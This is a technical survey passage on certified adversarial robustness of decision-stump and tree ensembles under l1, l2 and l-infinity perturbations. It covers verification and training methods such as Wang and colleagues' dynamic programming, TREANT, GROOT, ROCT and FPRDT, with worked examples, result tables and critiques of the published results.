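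The check works only within a group. If stumps 1 and 2 form one group and stump 3 is alone, the attacker can flip one stump in the first group, so that group contributes 0. The verifier then applies the full budget again to stump 3, which contributes −1 in the worst case. The bound is therefore −1, and the verifier cannot certify the point. Larger groups reduce this repeated counting of the budget, but they have more combinations of leaves to check.

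### What remains valid

An l-infinity certificate also covers changes of the same radius in every lp norm with $p>0$, including l1 and l2. It does not cover l0 changes, because an l0 attacker can move a feature by more than $\epsilon$.

An l-infinity certificate may greatly understate robustness in the other norms. The three-stump point has an l-infinity certificate for every radius below 0.15, which also proves robustness to l1 changes of that size, but no l1 change smaller than 0.25 flips its prediction. The gap grows with the number of features an attacker has to change. If flipping a prediction requires crossing 25 thresholds on different features, each 0.1 away, the smallest change that does so is 0.1 in l-infinity, 0.5 in l2 and 2.5 in l1.

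Training with a larger l-infinity radius cannot always close this gap. Wang and colleagues note that when features lie between 0 and 1, a radius as large as 1 is impossible because the attacker could replace any input with any other. A radius of 0.5 is already too large. It lets an attacker move every input to the point where all features equal 0.5, and the model can give that point only one label, so it cannot certify points of both classes. An l1 radius of 0.5 is a much weaker requirement, since it allows only one feature to move by 0.5, or ten features by 0.05 each.

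The tree-wise bound of Andriushchenko and Hein is also valid in every norm, but under a shared budget it lets the attacker use the full budget on every weak learner. In the three-stump example, each stump is within 0.2 of flipping, so the bound for l1 is −3, the same as for l-infinity.

Changing a stump's output requires moving only one feature, and a move on one feature has the same size in every lp norm with $p>0$, so the stump-wise bound is the same for l1, l2 and l-infinity at the same radius.

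For deeper trees, the bound depends on the norm because reaching a leaf may require moving several features. A leaf that requires moving two features by 0.10 and 0.15 is within a radius of 0.2 under l-infinity and l2 but not under l1. The bound applies the shared perturbation budget within each tree but not across trees.

The shared budget therefore makes these bounds looser and exact verification harder, but the bounds remain sound. Their looseness still affects training. For the three-stump point at an l1 radius of 0.2, the true robust loss is $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, while the bound gives $e^{3}$, or about 20. Boosting on the bound would give this point about 55 times the weight it should have, even though no allowed change can flip its prediction. Training stumps on this bound for l1 is the same as training them for l-infinity.

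Much of the training method would still work if the exact worst case were available. The robust loss stays convex in a new stump's two outputs whatever set of perturbations the attacker can choose from, so coordinate descent remains a reasonable way to minimise it. The difficulty is computing the loss, which would require solving a knapsack problem for every training point at every candidate threshold. A practical method for l1 or l2 needs a bound that is faster to compute but still accounts for the perturbation budget shared across features.

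## 2020: certified training for other norms by dynamic programming

Wang and colleagues verify stump ensembles under a shared budget by adapting the knapsack algorithm for small whole-number weights, which goes through every possible total. They round the attacker's moves to multiples of a small step, so the verifier is incomplete but fast enough to use in training. Theirs was the first certified training method for stumps and trees in l1, l2 and similar norms.

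### Dividing the budget on a grid

The verifier brings in one feature at a time. Let $D(r,j)$ be the lowest margin an attacker with budget $r$ can cause if the ensemble contains only the stumps on the first $j$ features. As before, $m_k(s)$ is the lowest contribution of feature $k$ when it can move by at most $s$. For l1,

$$D(r,\,j+1) = \min_{0\le s\le r}\big[D(r-s,\,j) + m_{j+1}(s)\big].$$

The attacker uses $s$ on the new feature and has $r-s$ left for the earlier ones. This method, which solves a problem by storing the answers to smaller versions of it, is called dynamic programming. After the last feature, $D(\epsilon,d)$ is the exact worst-case margin.

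The number of different budgets to track can double with every feature, so the exact calculation may take exponential time. Wang and colleagues therefore allow only budgets that are multiples of a step $\nu$, up to $P\nu$, the first multiple above $\epsilon$.

Simply rounding every move up to the grid would be unsound. The three-stump point is vulnerable at an l1 radius of 0.25, because stumps 1 and 2 are 0.10 and 0.15 away. With a step of 0.09, each of these moves rounds up to two steps, so together they need four. The radius rounds up to only three steps, or 0.27, and the verifier would certify a vulnerable point. The recursion prevents this with an extra 1:

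$$\tilde D(a\nu,\,j+1) = \min_{1\le b\le a}\big[\tilde D((a-b+1)\nu,\,j) + m_{j+1}(b\nu)\big].$$

The new feature can move by $b$ steps but takes only $b-1$ steps from the budget of the earlier features. Over all $d$ features, the moves can add up to $P+d-1$ steps, $d-1$ more than the rounded radius. Rounding a move up adds less than one step, so these extra steps are enough to cover every real attack after rounding. The result can be lower than the true worst-case margin but never higher. In the example, the attacker now has five steps. Flipping stump 3 uses one, and the other four are enough to flip stumps 1 and 2.

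Every feature uses at least one step, even if its value doesn't change, so the extra steps from unused features can't be used on other features. An attacker who crosses thresholds on $k$ features gains only $k-1$ extra steps. This makes the method usable on images, where $d$ is 784. Twenty stumps test at most 20 pixels, so with a step of 0.005 the attacker can exceed the radius by at most 0.1.

The next table shows the calculation for the three-stump example at an l1 radius of 0.2, with a step of 0.05. Each entry is the lowest margin for the budget at the top of its column.

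| Stumps included | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The first multiple of 0.05 above the radius is 0.25, so the answer is the last entry, −1. The verifier therefore does not certify the point, although its true worst-case margin is 1. An attacker who flips two stumps gets one extra step, for a total budget of 0.30, and flipping stumps 1 and 2 takes only 0.25. With a step of 0.01, the same attacker has a budget of 0.22, which is too little to flip both. The bound is then 1, so the verifier certifies the point.

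The verifier formula in Wang and colleagues' paper counts only moves strictly shorter than $b\nu$, while their training formulas also include moves of exactly $b\nu$, as here. Both versions are sound. With the strict version, a step of 0.05 also certifies this point, because thresholds exactly 0.10 and 0.15 away each need one more step.

The printed recursion subtracts the moves themselves, which is correct only for l1. For other norms, the $p$-th powers of the moves add up, so the grid has to divide $\epsilon^p$, and a feature that receives an amount $s$ can move by $s^{1/p}$. For l2 at radius 0.2, the budget is 0.04. Flipping stumps 1 and 2 uses 0.01 + 0.0225 = 0.0325, which is within the budget, so the attacker can lower the margin to −1. Adding the distances themselves would give 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25, more than the radius of 0.2, and on a fine grid the recursion would wrongly certify the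 point.

Wang and colleagues give a running time of $O(Pd+T)$ per point, which is reasonable if each feature has only a few thresholds. A finer grid gives a tighter bound but takes proportionally longer.

### Merging trees level by level

The grid method does not work for ensembles of deeper trees. It relies on each feature having its own group of stumps, but two trees may test the same feature. A single move of 0.15 can then change the output of both trees, and a table that added the move once for each tree would count it as 0.30. At a radius of 0.2, the method would wrongly treat this move as out of range and could certify a vulnerable point.

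For trees, Wang and colleagues instead extend the l-infinity verifier of Chen and colleagues, which merges trees into groups. That verifier treats the leaves as nodes of a graph and links two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. In a group of $K$ trees, it looks for cliques, sets of $K$ leaves that are all linked to each other. The intersection of the boxes in a clique is also a box, so the verifier can treat each clique as a leaf of one larger "virtual tree".

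It can then merge the virtual trees in the same way. With groups of three and two levels, 20 trees become seven virtual trees and then three. The verifier adds up the worst leaf value of each of the three. Further levels tighten the bound, which becomes exact when only one virtual tree remains, but the number of cliques can grow exponentially. Stopping after any level still gives a valid bound.

A shared budget also requires checking that each clique's region is within $\epsilon$ of the input. The paper's text describes this check correctly, but the published pseudocode reverses it, returning "false" for regions within that distance and "true" for the rest. A literal implementation would therefore discard the combinations it should keep.

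Wang and colleagues compared both verifiers with the mixed-integer program on ensembles of 20 stumps or 20 trees that they had trained with Andriushchenko and Hein's l-infinity method. The table gives the exact l1 error followed by the certified error, both in percent, and each verifier's speedup over the solver.

| Dataset | l1 radius | Stumps | Speedup | Trees | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
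| breast-cancer | 0.3 | 10.94 / 10.94 | 120 | 8.03 / 8.03 | 3 |
| diabetes | 0.05 | 35.06 / 35.06 | 40 | 33.12 / 33.12 | 2.3 |
| Sandals vs sneakers | 0.1 | 10.45 / 10.55 | 81 | 10.0 / 10.0 | 8.2 |
| MNIST 1 vs 5 | 0.3 | 3.30 / 3.35 | 71 | 4.20 / 4.20 | 8 |
| MNIST 2 vs 6 | 0.3 | 9.64 / 9.69 | 82 | 8.60 / 8.80 | 8.2 |

The certified error is within about 2% of the exact error in every case. The solver needed at most 0.11 seconds per point on these small models, so the speedup matters mainly for training.

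These cases are easy for a verifier, however, because the l1 radius equals the l-infinity radius used in training. Training keeps most thresholds at least that far from the data, so the attacker can rarely cross two within the l1 budget. On breast-cancer and diabetes, the stumps' exact l-infinity error equals their l1 error, so having to share the budget across features did not weaken the attacker. Wang and colleagues do not report this comparison at larger l1 radii, where the attacker has more combinations available and the rounding could matter more.

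They also ran their exact l0 verifier on the stump ensembles. Changing a single feature raised the error to 95.6% on breast-cancer and 100% on diabetes, where the models rely on very few features. The errors on the image pairs were 16.4% for sandals vs sneakers, 4.5% for MNIST 1 vs 5 and 26.4% for MNIST 2 vs 6. On MNIST 1 vs 5, an attacker could change 3.3 pixels on average without affecting the prediction. Training against l-infinity changes therefore gave some l0 robustness on images but almost none on the two tabular datasets.

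### Training stumps with the table

To add a stump on feature $j$ with threshold $b$, the training algorithm first fills in the table for all the other features. Call its last row $\tilde D_{\setminus j}$. It then considers two cases, depending on which side of the new threshold the attacker chooses. Let $h_l(s)$ be the lowest contribution of the existing stumps on feature $j$ if the feature moves by at most $s$ and ends up below $b$, and $h_r(s)$ the same for values from $b$ upwards. If a move of $s$ cannot reach a side, its value is infinite. The two cases give

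$$M_l = \min_{1\le a\le P}\big[\tilde D_{\setminus j}((P-a+1)\nu) + h_l(a\nu)\big], \qquad M_r = \min_{1\le a\le P}\big[\tilde D_{\setminus j}((P-a+1)\nu) + h_r(a\nu)\big],$$

and the new bound on the worst-case margin is

$$\min\big(M_l + y\,w_l,\;\; M_r + y\,(w_l+w_r)\big).$$

In the earlier l-infinity example, a new stump on feature 1 with a threshold of 0.55 and a left output of 0 raised the worst-case margin of the three-stump point from −3 to −1. Under l1 with the same radius of 0.2 and a step of 0.01, both $M_l$ and $M_r$ are 1:

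- If feature 1 stays below 0.55, the attacker can flip stump 2 or stump 3.
- If feature 1 moves to 0.55 or beyond, the attacker can flip stump 1, or stop at 0.55 and flip stump 2.

The bound is therefore $1+\min(0,w_r)$, which a positive step does not improve. The point is already robust, so boosting can concentrate on points that an l1 attacker can flip.

For a fixed threshold, $M_l$ and $M_r$ are constants, so the loss is again jointly convex in $w_l$ and $w_r$. Wang and colleagues use the same coordinate descent as for l-infinity to minimise an upper bound on the robust loss. The bound becomes tighter as the step shrinks.

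The tables can be reused across candidate thresholds. An ensemble of $T$ stumps needs at most $T+1$ tables per training point in each round: one for each feature already in use, which leaves out that feature's stumps, and one with all the existing stumps, for features not yet used.

### Raising the radius gradually

Wang and colleagues found that training works better if the radius starts small and grows as they add stumps. They explain that if the radius is large from the start, the first few stumps allow too much perturbation, which makes it harder for later stumps to use the budget that the features share.

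At an l1 radius of 1.0, which they use for several datasets, an attacker can move any single feature across any threshold, because all features lie between 0 and 1. The attacker can therefore choose the first stump's output at every training point, so the stump with the lowest robust loss has the same output on both sides of its threshold. The same is true of the second stump, so boosting never adds a stump that depends on the input. A group of stumps can still be robust at this radius. If three stumps test different features and each threshold is 0.6 away, the attacker can flip only one of them, and the other two outvote it.

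Wang and colleagues chose the schedule length by trial, and the best lengths were close to the ratio of the new radius to the l-infinity radius. For an l1 radius of 1.0 and an l-infinity radius of 0.3, they tried lengths of 2, 3 and 4. For trees, the radius grows with depth instead.

At a fixed radius, adding the best new stump never increases the bound on the robust loss. The schedule removes this guarantee because a stump that helps at a radius of 0.3 may increase the loss at 1.0. The finished ensemble can therefore be less robust at the full radius than a model that always predicts the same class.

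### Budgets that shrink inside a tree

In a tree, the attacker uses up budget on the way to a node. For each training point, Wang and colleagues add up the distances to the thresholds on the path that the point has to cross, and give the next split only what remains:

$$\epsilon(x) = \Big(\epsilon^p - \sum_{t\in E}|x_{j_t}-b_t|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $E$ is the set of tests on the path whose results the attacker must change. For the point (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) at radius 0.2, crossing a threshold at 0.60 on feature 1 leaves 0.10 under l1 and 0.17 under l2. To keep this calculation simple, each path uses a feature only once.

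Verifying the earlier trees exactly at every split would take too long, so the method uses the tree-wise bound of Andriushchenko and Hein, which assumes the attacker can use the full perturbation budget on every tree.

The printed formula can also err in the opposite direction, because it allows the earlier trees only the remaining budget $\epsilon(x)$. Suppose reaching a node requires moving feature 1 by 0.15, which leaves 0.05 of an l1 budget of 0.2. If an earlier tree has a threshold 0.10 away on feature 1, that move has already changed the tree's output, but the formula treats the threshold as out of reach. The training objective as printed is therefore not always an upper bound on the robust loss. This does not invalidate the reported test errors, which come from verifying the finished models.

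### Results for stumps

The table compares stumps trained for l-infinity with stumps trained for l1. It gives the ordinary test error followed by the exact l1 robust error, both in percent. The ensembles have 20 stumps, or 40 in the rows for image pairs where the two radii differ.

| Dataset | l1 radius | l-infinity radius | Trained for l-infinity | Trained for l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes | 0.05 | 0.05 | 29.2 / 35.06 | 27.27 / 31.82 |
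| Sandals vs sneakers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 7.50 / 10.45 | 7.10 / 10.35 |
| MNIST 1 vs 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.68 / 3.30 | 1.28 / 2.81 |
| MNIST 2 vs 6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.52 / 9.64 | 3.71 / 8.24 |
| breast-cancer | 1.0 | 0.3 | 4.37 / 99.27 | 1.46 / 35.77 |
| Sandals vs sneakers | 0.5 | 0.2 | 9.25 / 57.05 | 12.40 / 32.20 |
| MNIST 1 vs 5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.33 / 17.46 | 4.49 / 16.23 |
| MNIST 2 vs 6 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 3.91 / 44.22 | 7.73 / 33.46 |

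Wang and colleagues write that they chose the radii so that neither ball contains the other, but in four of the eight rows the radii are equal, so the l1 ball lies inside the l-infinity ball. In those rows, training for l1 rather than l-infinity lowered the robust error only a little, by between 0.1 and 1.4 percentage points on the image pairs and by five of the 154 test points on diabetes. The ordinary error also fell slightly each time, which fits their explanation that l-infinity training gives up some accuracy to guard against changes an l1 attacker cannot make.

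With a larger l1 radius, the gains were much bigger in three of the four rows. On the breast-cancer dataset, l1 training reduced the stumps' robust error from nearly 100% to 35.8%, and their error on unaltered test points also fell, to 1.5%. Always predicting "benign" would give a similar robust error, since about 35% of the patients in that dataset have malignant tumours, but its error without any attack would also be about 35%.

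On MNIST 1 vs 5 at radius 1.0, the benefit of l1 training is doubtful. Of the 2,027 test images, it protects 25 more against attack but misclassifies 64 more when there is no attack.

A certificate at an l1 radius of 1.0 also covers replacing any one feature with any valid value, so training for l1 can address the single-feature attacks that defeated the l-infinity models on breast-cancer. But it weakens l-infinity robustness. In the four rows with different radii, l1-trained stumps had an l-infinity error 6.6 to 8.3 points higher than stumps trained for l-infinity.

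One pair of figures for the l-infinity-trained stumps is inconsistent. On MNIST 2 vs 6 at radius 0.3, their reported l1 error is 9.64% and their l-infinity error is 8.63%. A single model cannot have a higher l1 error than l-infinity error at the same radius, because every allowed l1 change is also an allowed l-infinity change. The one-point difference is too small to affect the large gains, but it is comparable to the gains at equal radii.

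The baseline may also be weaker than necessary. For MNIST at an l1 radius of 1.0, Wang and colleagues report l-infinity training only at a radius of 0.3. A radius of 0.4 would push the thresholds on nearly black or white pixels closer to the middle, so crossing each one would take a larger perturbation. Some of the improvement might therefore have been possible with the existing training method.

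For l2, the robust error fell from 99.3% to 39.4% on breast-cancer (radius 0.7), from 81.1% to 49.6% on sandals vs sneakers (radius 0.4) and, at radius 0.8, from 66.5% to 36.6% on MNIST 1 vs 5 and from 85.5% to 77.0% on MNIST 2 vs 6. The ordinary error rose by 3 to 10 points. These radii are demanding. An attacker with an l2 budget of 0.8 can cross seven thresholds that are each 0.3 away, while an l1 budget of 1.0 is enough for only three.

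The l2-trained stumps have a robust error of 77.0% on MNIST 2 vs 6, which is worse than the roughly 48% from always predicting "2". Much better models were possible, since Horváth and colleagues reduced the certified error in this setting to 10.4% two years later.

### Results for trees

The tree experiments used three to five trees of depth 5. To save time, Wang and colleagues trained them on only some of the roughly 12,000 images per image pair: 5,000 for l1 and 1,000 for l2. The table again gives ordinary error and robust error in the stated norm, in percent.

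| Dataset | Norm and radius | Trained for l-infinity | Trained for the stated norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandals vs sneakers | l1, 0.5 | 7.85 / 89.54 | 18.71 / 65.18 |
| breast-cancer | l1, 1.0 | 0.73 / 99.63 | 9.56 / 47.05 |
| MNIST 1 vs 5 | l1, 0.8 | 0.64 / 64.11 | 4.59 / 36.23 |
| MNIST 2 vs 6 | l1, 0.6 | 1.96 / 52.33 | 7.64 / 39.67 |
| Sandals vs sneakers | l2, 0.4 | 7.65 / 93.49 | 17.36 / 68.23 |
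| breast-cancer | l2, 0.8 | 1.47 / 97.79 | 12.50 / 55.88 |
| MNIST 1 vs 5 | l2, 0.8 | 2.12 / 97.72 | 23.25 / 50.54 |
| MNIST 2 vs 6 | l2, 0.8 | 3.12 / 100.0 | 19.80 / 93.56 |

The robust error fell in every row, by 6 to 53 points, but the resulting models are poor. On sandals vs sneakers, the l1-trained trees misclassify 18.7% of the test images without an attack and up to 65.2% with one. The two classes are equally common in the test set, so always predicting "sandal" would give a robust error of 50%.

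The trees also did worse than stumps in the two l1 settings that both experiments covered. On sandals vs sneakers, the robust error was 65.2% for trees and 32.2% for stumps. On breast-cancer, it was 47.1% for trees and 35.8% for stumps. Under l-infinity, trees had beaten stumps on seven of eight datasets.

Horváth and colleagues conclude from these results that tree ensembles are much more sensitive than stumps to changes in norms like l1 and l2, and consider it a minor limitation that their method cannot handle tree ensembles. The evidence is weak. The stump ensembles had 20 to 40 members and the tree ensembles at most five, so an attacker had fewer outputs to change in the tree ensembles. On the image pair, the trees also had less than half of the training data. The trees' training bound let the attacker reuse the budget on every tree, while the stumps' table divided it among all the features.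 The experiments do not separate these disadvantages from any weakness of trees themselves.

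## Other algorithms for training robust trees, 2020 to 2025

Most other training methods from these years build a single robust tree, which can be used alone, in a random forest or as a weak learner in boosting. Verifying a single tree exactly is fast in every norm, but growing one is harder, because a split that looks robust when the algorithm makes it may no longer be robust after later splits.

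### A shared budget for edits

*TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) describes the attacker by a list of rules. Each rule specifies a feature, the values to which it applies, the range of allowed changes and how much of the attacker's budget it uses. The attacker can apply rules in any order, and more than once, until the budget runs out. In the paper's test on census data, adding up to $2,000 to a person's capital gains uses 50 units of budget, and adding up to four working hours a week uses 100. An attacker with a budget of 120 can make either change but not both.

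The features therefore share a budget, so the attacker cannot perturb each one independently as under the l-infinity norm. A rule uses the same amount of the budget however far it moves the feature within its range, so the closest norm is l0 with a different weight for each feature. In the three-stump example, suppose that moving any feature by up to 0.2 uses 1 unit of the budget. A budget of 1 or 2 then gives the same worst-case margins as changing one or two features under l0. With a budget of 3 and each rule limited to one use, the attacker can reach exactly the l-infinity ball of radius 0.2.

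For each candidate split, TREANT divides the training points into those that always go left ($D_l$), those that always go right ($D_r$) and those that the attacker can send either way ($D_u$). It then looks for the outputs $v_l$ and $v_r$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i\in D_l}\ell(v_l,y_i)+\sum_{i\in D_r}\ell(v_r,y_i)+\sum_{i\in D_u}\max\{\ell(v_l,y_i),\,\ell(v_r,y_i)\}.$$

This is the exact worst case for the split, and it is convex if the loss $\ell$ is convex. A numerical solver finds the outputs, so the algorithm does not have to check each of the attacker's possible arrangements.

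A later split can still give the attacker a better option. Calzavara and colleagues show this with seven points labeled −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2, using squared error as the loss. The attacker can send the point labeled 0 to either side of the first split. The best outputs are −1.5 on the left and 1.6 on the right, and the attacker maximizes the loss by sending that point right, for a total of 3.7. Splitting the right leaf again gives outputs of 1 and 2, which would reduce the total to 2.5 if the point stayed on the right. But its loss is now higher on the left, so the attacker sends it there, and the total rises to 3.75.

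TREANT prevents this by requiring that the point's loss on the right stay at least as high as on the left. The new leaf must then output 1.5 instead of 1, and the worst-case loss falls to 3. Andriushchenko and Hein deal with the same problem by pruning the finished tree. TREANT's constraints avoid the bad splits in the first place, but they also rule out some trees that might have been good.

To enforce the budget, the algorithm records how much of it the attacker has already used to bring each point to a node. As in the method of Wang and colleagues, this requires that no path test an editable feature more than once. The guarantee covers a single tree. In a forest, TREANT trains each tree separately, as if the attacker could use the whole budget on it.

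Calzavara and colleagues tested forests of these trees on three tabular datasets. The table gives the accuracy under the strongest attack, in percent, for models trained with the same budget.

| Dataset | TREANT forest | Trained on attacks | Worst-case splits | Always predicting the larger class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 84.2 | 78.8 | 74.4 | 75 |
| Wine quality | 72.8 | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63 |
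| Credit default | 80.9 | 77.7 | 75.9 | 78 |

TREANT did best on all three, although on credit default it was only three points better than a constant prediction. Worst-case splits did worse than a constant prediction every time. They also did worse than training on attacks, whereas in Andriushchenko and Hein's tests they usually did better. One likely reason for the difference is that Calzavara and colleagues generated the training attacks by exhaustive search, which finds stronger attacks than random search.

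### Separate limits for each feature

*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* sets separate limits on increases and decreases to each feature. Its main example is a detector of spam links on Twitter, where one feature is the total geographical distance covered by a chain of redirects. A spammer can increase this distance at almost no cost, but reducing it is expensive, so the training method allows a large increase and only a small decrease.

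The allowed changes form a box, so the features remain independent. The stump certificate of Andriushchenko and Hein would need only a separate interval for each feature. If the three features in the example can increase by 0.05, 0.20 and 0.10, only stump 2 can flip, so the worst-case margin is 1 and the point is robust. The paper calls its attacker model as expressive as TREANT's rules, but a fixed box cannot express a total budget, which the paper leaves to future work.

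To score a split, the method takes the points near the threshold one at a time and puts each on whichever side makes the score worse. In the earlier eight-point example, this finds the arrangement that removes all the split's value, which the four-case approximation from *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* misses. On four datasets, the method found a more damaging arrangement than the four cases for 88% to 99.7% of the splits, but a less damaging one for up to 8.6%. It is therefore a better approximation, but it gives no guarantee.

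With equal limits for all features, fooling the resulting boosted trees took l-infinity changes 1.25 times as large, on average, as fooling trees trained with the four cases. Part of this gain came from giving up accuracy, which fell from 96.0% to 93.7% on ijcnn1. In the Twitter test, evading the best model cost the attacker 10.6 times as much as evading an ordinary model. The attacker's costs for changing features in that test follow the same ranking as the training limits, so the result depends on the ranking being right.

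Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, replace the search with a formula. Their algorithm, GROOT, scores splits by Gini impurity, which for a group with $n_0$ points of one class and $n_1$ of the other is $2n_0n_1/(n_0+n_1)^2$. It is 0 if all the points have the same label and 0.5 if the classes are equally common. Suppose a node has $N_0$ and $N_1$ points of the two classes, of which $L_0$ and $L_1$ always go left. If the attacker sends $y$ and $x$ of the movable points left as well, the split becomes worthless, as with information gain, when the two fractions on the left are equal:

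$$\frac{L_0+y}{N_0}=\frac{L_1+x}{N_1}.$$

GROOT chooses the solution closest to the unattacked arrangement, rounds it to whole numbers and clips it to the possible range. This takes constant time per threshold.

Clipping out-of-range values can miss the worst case. Suppose each class has ten points. Three class-0 points and one class-1 point are fixed on the left, and four points of each class start on the right but can move to the left. Let $x$ and $y$ be the numbers of class-1 and class-0 points that move. The closest solution is $x=1$, $y=-1$, which is clipped to $x=1$, $y=0$ and leaves three class-0 points and two class-1 points on the left. An attacker could instead move two class-1 points, making the split worthless by putting three points of each class on the left.

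GROOT also lets the user set how far an attacker can move each feature in each direction, and whether attackers come from both classes or only one. A benign sender, for example, has no reason to make an email look like spam. Another parameter sets the share of attackers who alter their data.

Vos and Verwer compared trees of depth 4 on 14 datasets at an l-infinity radius of 0.1. They allowed TREANT to edit each feature only once, so that repeated edits could not move it farther than the radius. In their table, robust accuracy averages 76.9% for GROOT, 76.6% for TREANT, 74.9% for worst-case splits and 55.9% for ordinary trees. GROOT was about a hundred times as fast as TREANT.

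### The best possible robust tree

All these algorithms choose one split at a time, so the finished tree may be far from the best one. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2021) searches over whole trees instead. Its method, ROCT, minimises the number of training points that can reach a leaf predicting the wrong class.

Vos and Verwer formulated the training of a single tree so that it needs no separate attack step. Each training point has two yes-or-no variables at every test, one for whether it can go left and one for whether it can go right, and both can be true. A constraint counts the point as an error if it can follow every step on the path to a leaf with the wrong label. A solver then chooses the features, thresholds and leaf labels that minimise the errors. They wrote the problem both as a MILP and as a maximum satisfiability problem,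 where the solver tries to satisfy as many logical conditions as possible.

Given enough time, the solver finds the best tree of the chosen depth. Greedy algorithms can fail completely on a checkerboard pattern, where no single split helps but three splits together separate the classes. On real data, however, the greedy algorithm GROOT usually came within 5% of the optimal tree's robust accuracy on the training data, and was about 13% lower in the worst case. This comparison covers only the depths at which Vos and Verwer could prove that a tree was optimal. For most datasets they could do so only up to depth 2, so the results do not show how well greedy methods do on deeper trees.

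With 30 minutes per tree, the average robust test accuracy on eight datasets ranged from 69.2% to 73.5% across six versions of ROCT, GROOT and TREANT. The best result came from the MILP version that starts with GROOT's tree and improves it.

The paper also gives an upper limit on the robust accuracy of any classifier. If the balls around two training points of opposite classes overlap, no model can be robust at both. When such points are paired so that no point belongs to more than one pair, each pair adds at least one robust error. The largest possible number of pairs is therefore a lower bound on the number of robust errors, and a standard matching algorithm finds it quickly. In the earlier four-point dataset, only the points at 0.45 and 0.55 form a pair, so a model can be robust on at most three of the four points, as the robust stump is.

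Many earlier tests used radii chosen without such a check. The limit shows that at a radius of 0.1, no model can do better on the blood-transfusion dataset than always predicting the larger class. This probably explains why ordinary trees tied with GROOT at 76.9% on that dataset in the 2020 comparison.

### Counting the wrong leaves within reach

Guo, Teng and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting*, minimise the same error as ROCT but choose one split at a time. For each training point, their algorithm, FPRDT, keeps a count $E_i$ of the reachable leaves that predict the wrong class. The point is robust if $E_i=0$.

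When the algorithm considers splitting a leaf, it first checks whether each point can reach a wrong leaf elsewhere in the tree, by subtracting 1 from $E_i$ if the current leaf is one of the wrong leaves. If the result is above zero, the split can't make the point robust, so the algorithm ignores the point when choosing the split. For the other points, it counts the errors that each of the four possible pairs of labels for the two new leaves would cause. It makes the best split only if this reduces the total number of errors.

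This corrects the weakness of fitting each node as if the attacker had no other choice. It also ensures that every split lowers the robust training error, so the algorithm needs no constraints or pruning to protect earlier progress. FPRDT can still stop too early: on a perfectly balanced checkerboard, no first split reduces the error, so it would not make one.

A point's status can change only when the threshold crosses $x_{ij}-\epsilon$, $x_{ij}$ or $x_{ij}+\epsilon$, which gives at most $3n$ values per feature. The algorithm sorts these values and goes through them in order, updating six running counts in constant time at each one. Choosing a split therefore takes $O(n\log n)$ time per feature.

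On the four-point dataset, FPRDT starts with one leaf, which misclassifies two points whichever label it has. A split at 0.5 still gives two errors. A split at 0.65, with −1 on the left and +1 on the right, leaves only the point at 0.55 wrong. No further split can reduce the error, because no model can do better on this dataset.

### Why adversarial Gini impurity gives no guarantee

Guo and colleagues also prove that GROOT and other methods based on worst-case Gini impurity minimise a lower bound on a robust loss. The proof begins with ordinary trees and labels of +1 and −1. If a leaf holds $n$ points and outputs their average label, its total squared error is $2n$ times its Gini impurity. For example, a leaf with three positive points and one negative point has an impurity of 0.375, an output of 0.5 and a squared error of 3. Minimising the size-weighted impurity is therefore the same as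 minimising squared error.

Under attack, the two differ. The robust squared error charges each point for the worst leaf it can reach, but the Gini methods assign each point to a single leaf. Write $g(i)$ for that leaf, $R_i$ for the set of leaves that point $i$ can reach and $v_j$ for the output of leaf $j$. Since $g(i)$ is in $R_i$,

$$\sum_i (v_{g(i)}-y_i)^2 \;\le\; \sum_i \max_{j\in R_i}(v_j-y_i)^2.$$

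The left side is what the algorithm minimises, and the right side is the actual robust loss. In TREANT's seven-point example, the assigned leaves gave a loss of 2.5, but an attacker could cause a loss of 3.75. A low value of the minimised loss therefore does not limit the loss an attacker can cause. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the robust training error of GROOT and of worst-case splits sometimes rose as the trees grew.

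The theorem does not imply that such trees perform badly. GROOT was close to optimal in the tests at small depths.

### Boosting with the faster trees

PRAdaBoost, the boosting method in the same paper, uses FPRDT trees as weak learners. Each tree $h_t$ outputs +1 or −1 and has a vote $\alpha_t$. The exponential loss of the ensemble is a product with one factor per tree, and the method bounds the worst case of the product by the product of the worst cases:

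$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-y\alpha_t h_t(x+\delta)} \;\le\; \prod_{t=1}^{T}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} e^{-y\alpha_t h_t(x+\delta)}.$$

Taking logarithms turns this into the tree-wise bound of Andriushchenko and Hein. The methods differ in how they fit a tree. Andriushchenko and Hein choose splits and leaf values using the exponential loss, while PRAdaBoost minimises the weighted number of non-robust points and then assigns a single voting weight to the whole tree.

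If $e_t$ is the weighted robust error of tree $t$, the best vote is $\alpha_t=\frac12\ln\frac{1-e_t}{e_t}$. The algorithm multiplies a point's weight by $e^{\alpha_t}$ if an attacker can make the tree misclassify it and by $e^{-\alpha_t}$ otherwise. The total weight then shrinks by a factor of $2\sqrt{e_t(1-e_t)}$ per round. With $\gamma_t=\frac12-e_t$, this factor is at most $e^{-2\gamma_t^2}$, which gives the convergence theorem:

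$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbb{1}\big[H(x_i+\delta)\ne y_i\big]\;\le\;\exp\Big(-2\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma_t^2\Big),$$

where $H$ is the prediction of the finished ensemble. If every tree has a weighted robust error of 40%, the robust training error after 100 trees is at most $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%.

The theorem requires every tree to do better than random guessing under attack, so $\gamma_t$ must be positive. To drive the bound to zero, the trees must keep a fixed advantage in every round, which is much harder than in ordinary boosting. Whenever two training points with opposite labels have overlapping balls, as in the four-point dataset, some robust training error always remains, so the advantage must eventually shrink towards zero. The theorem also covers only training points.

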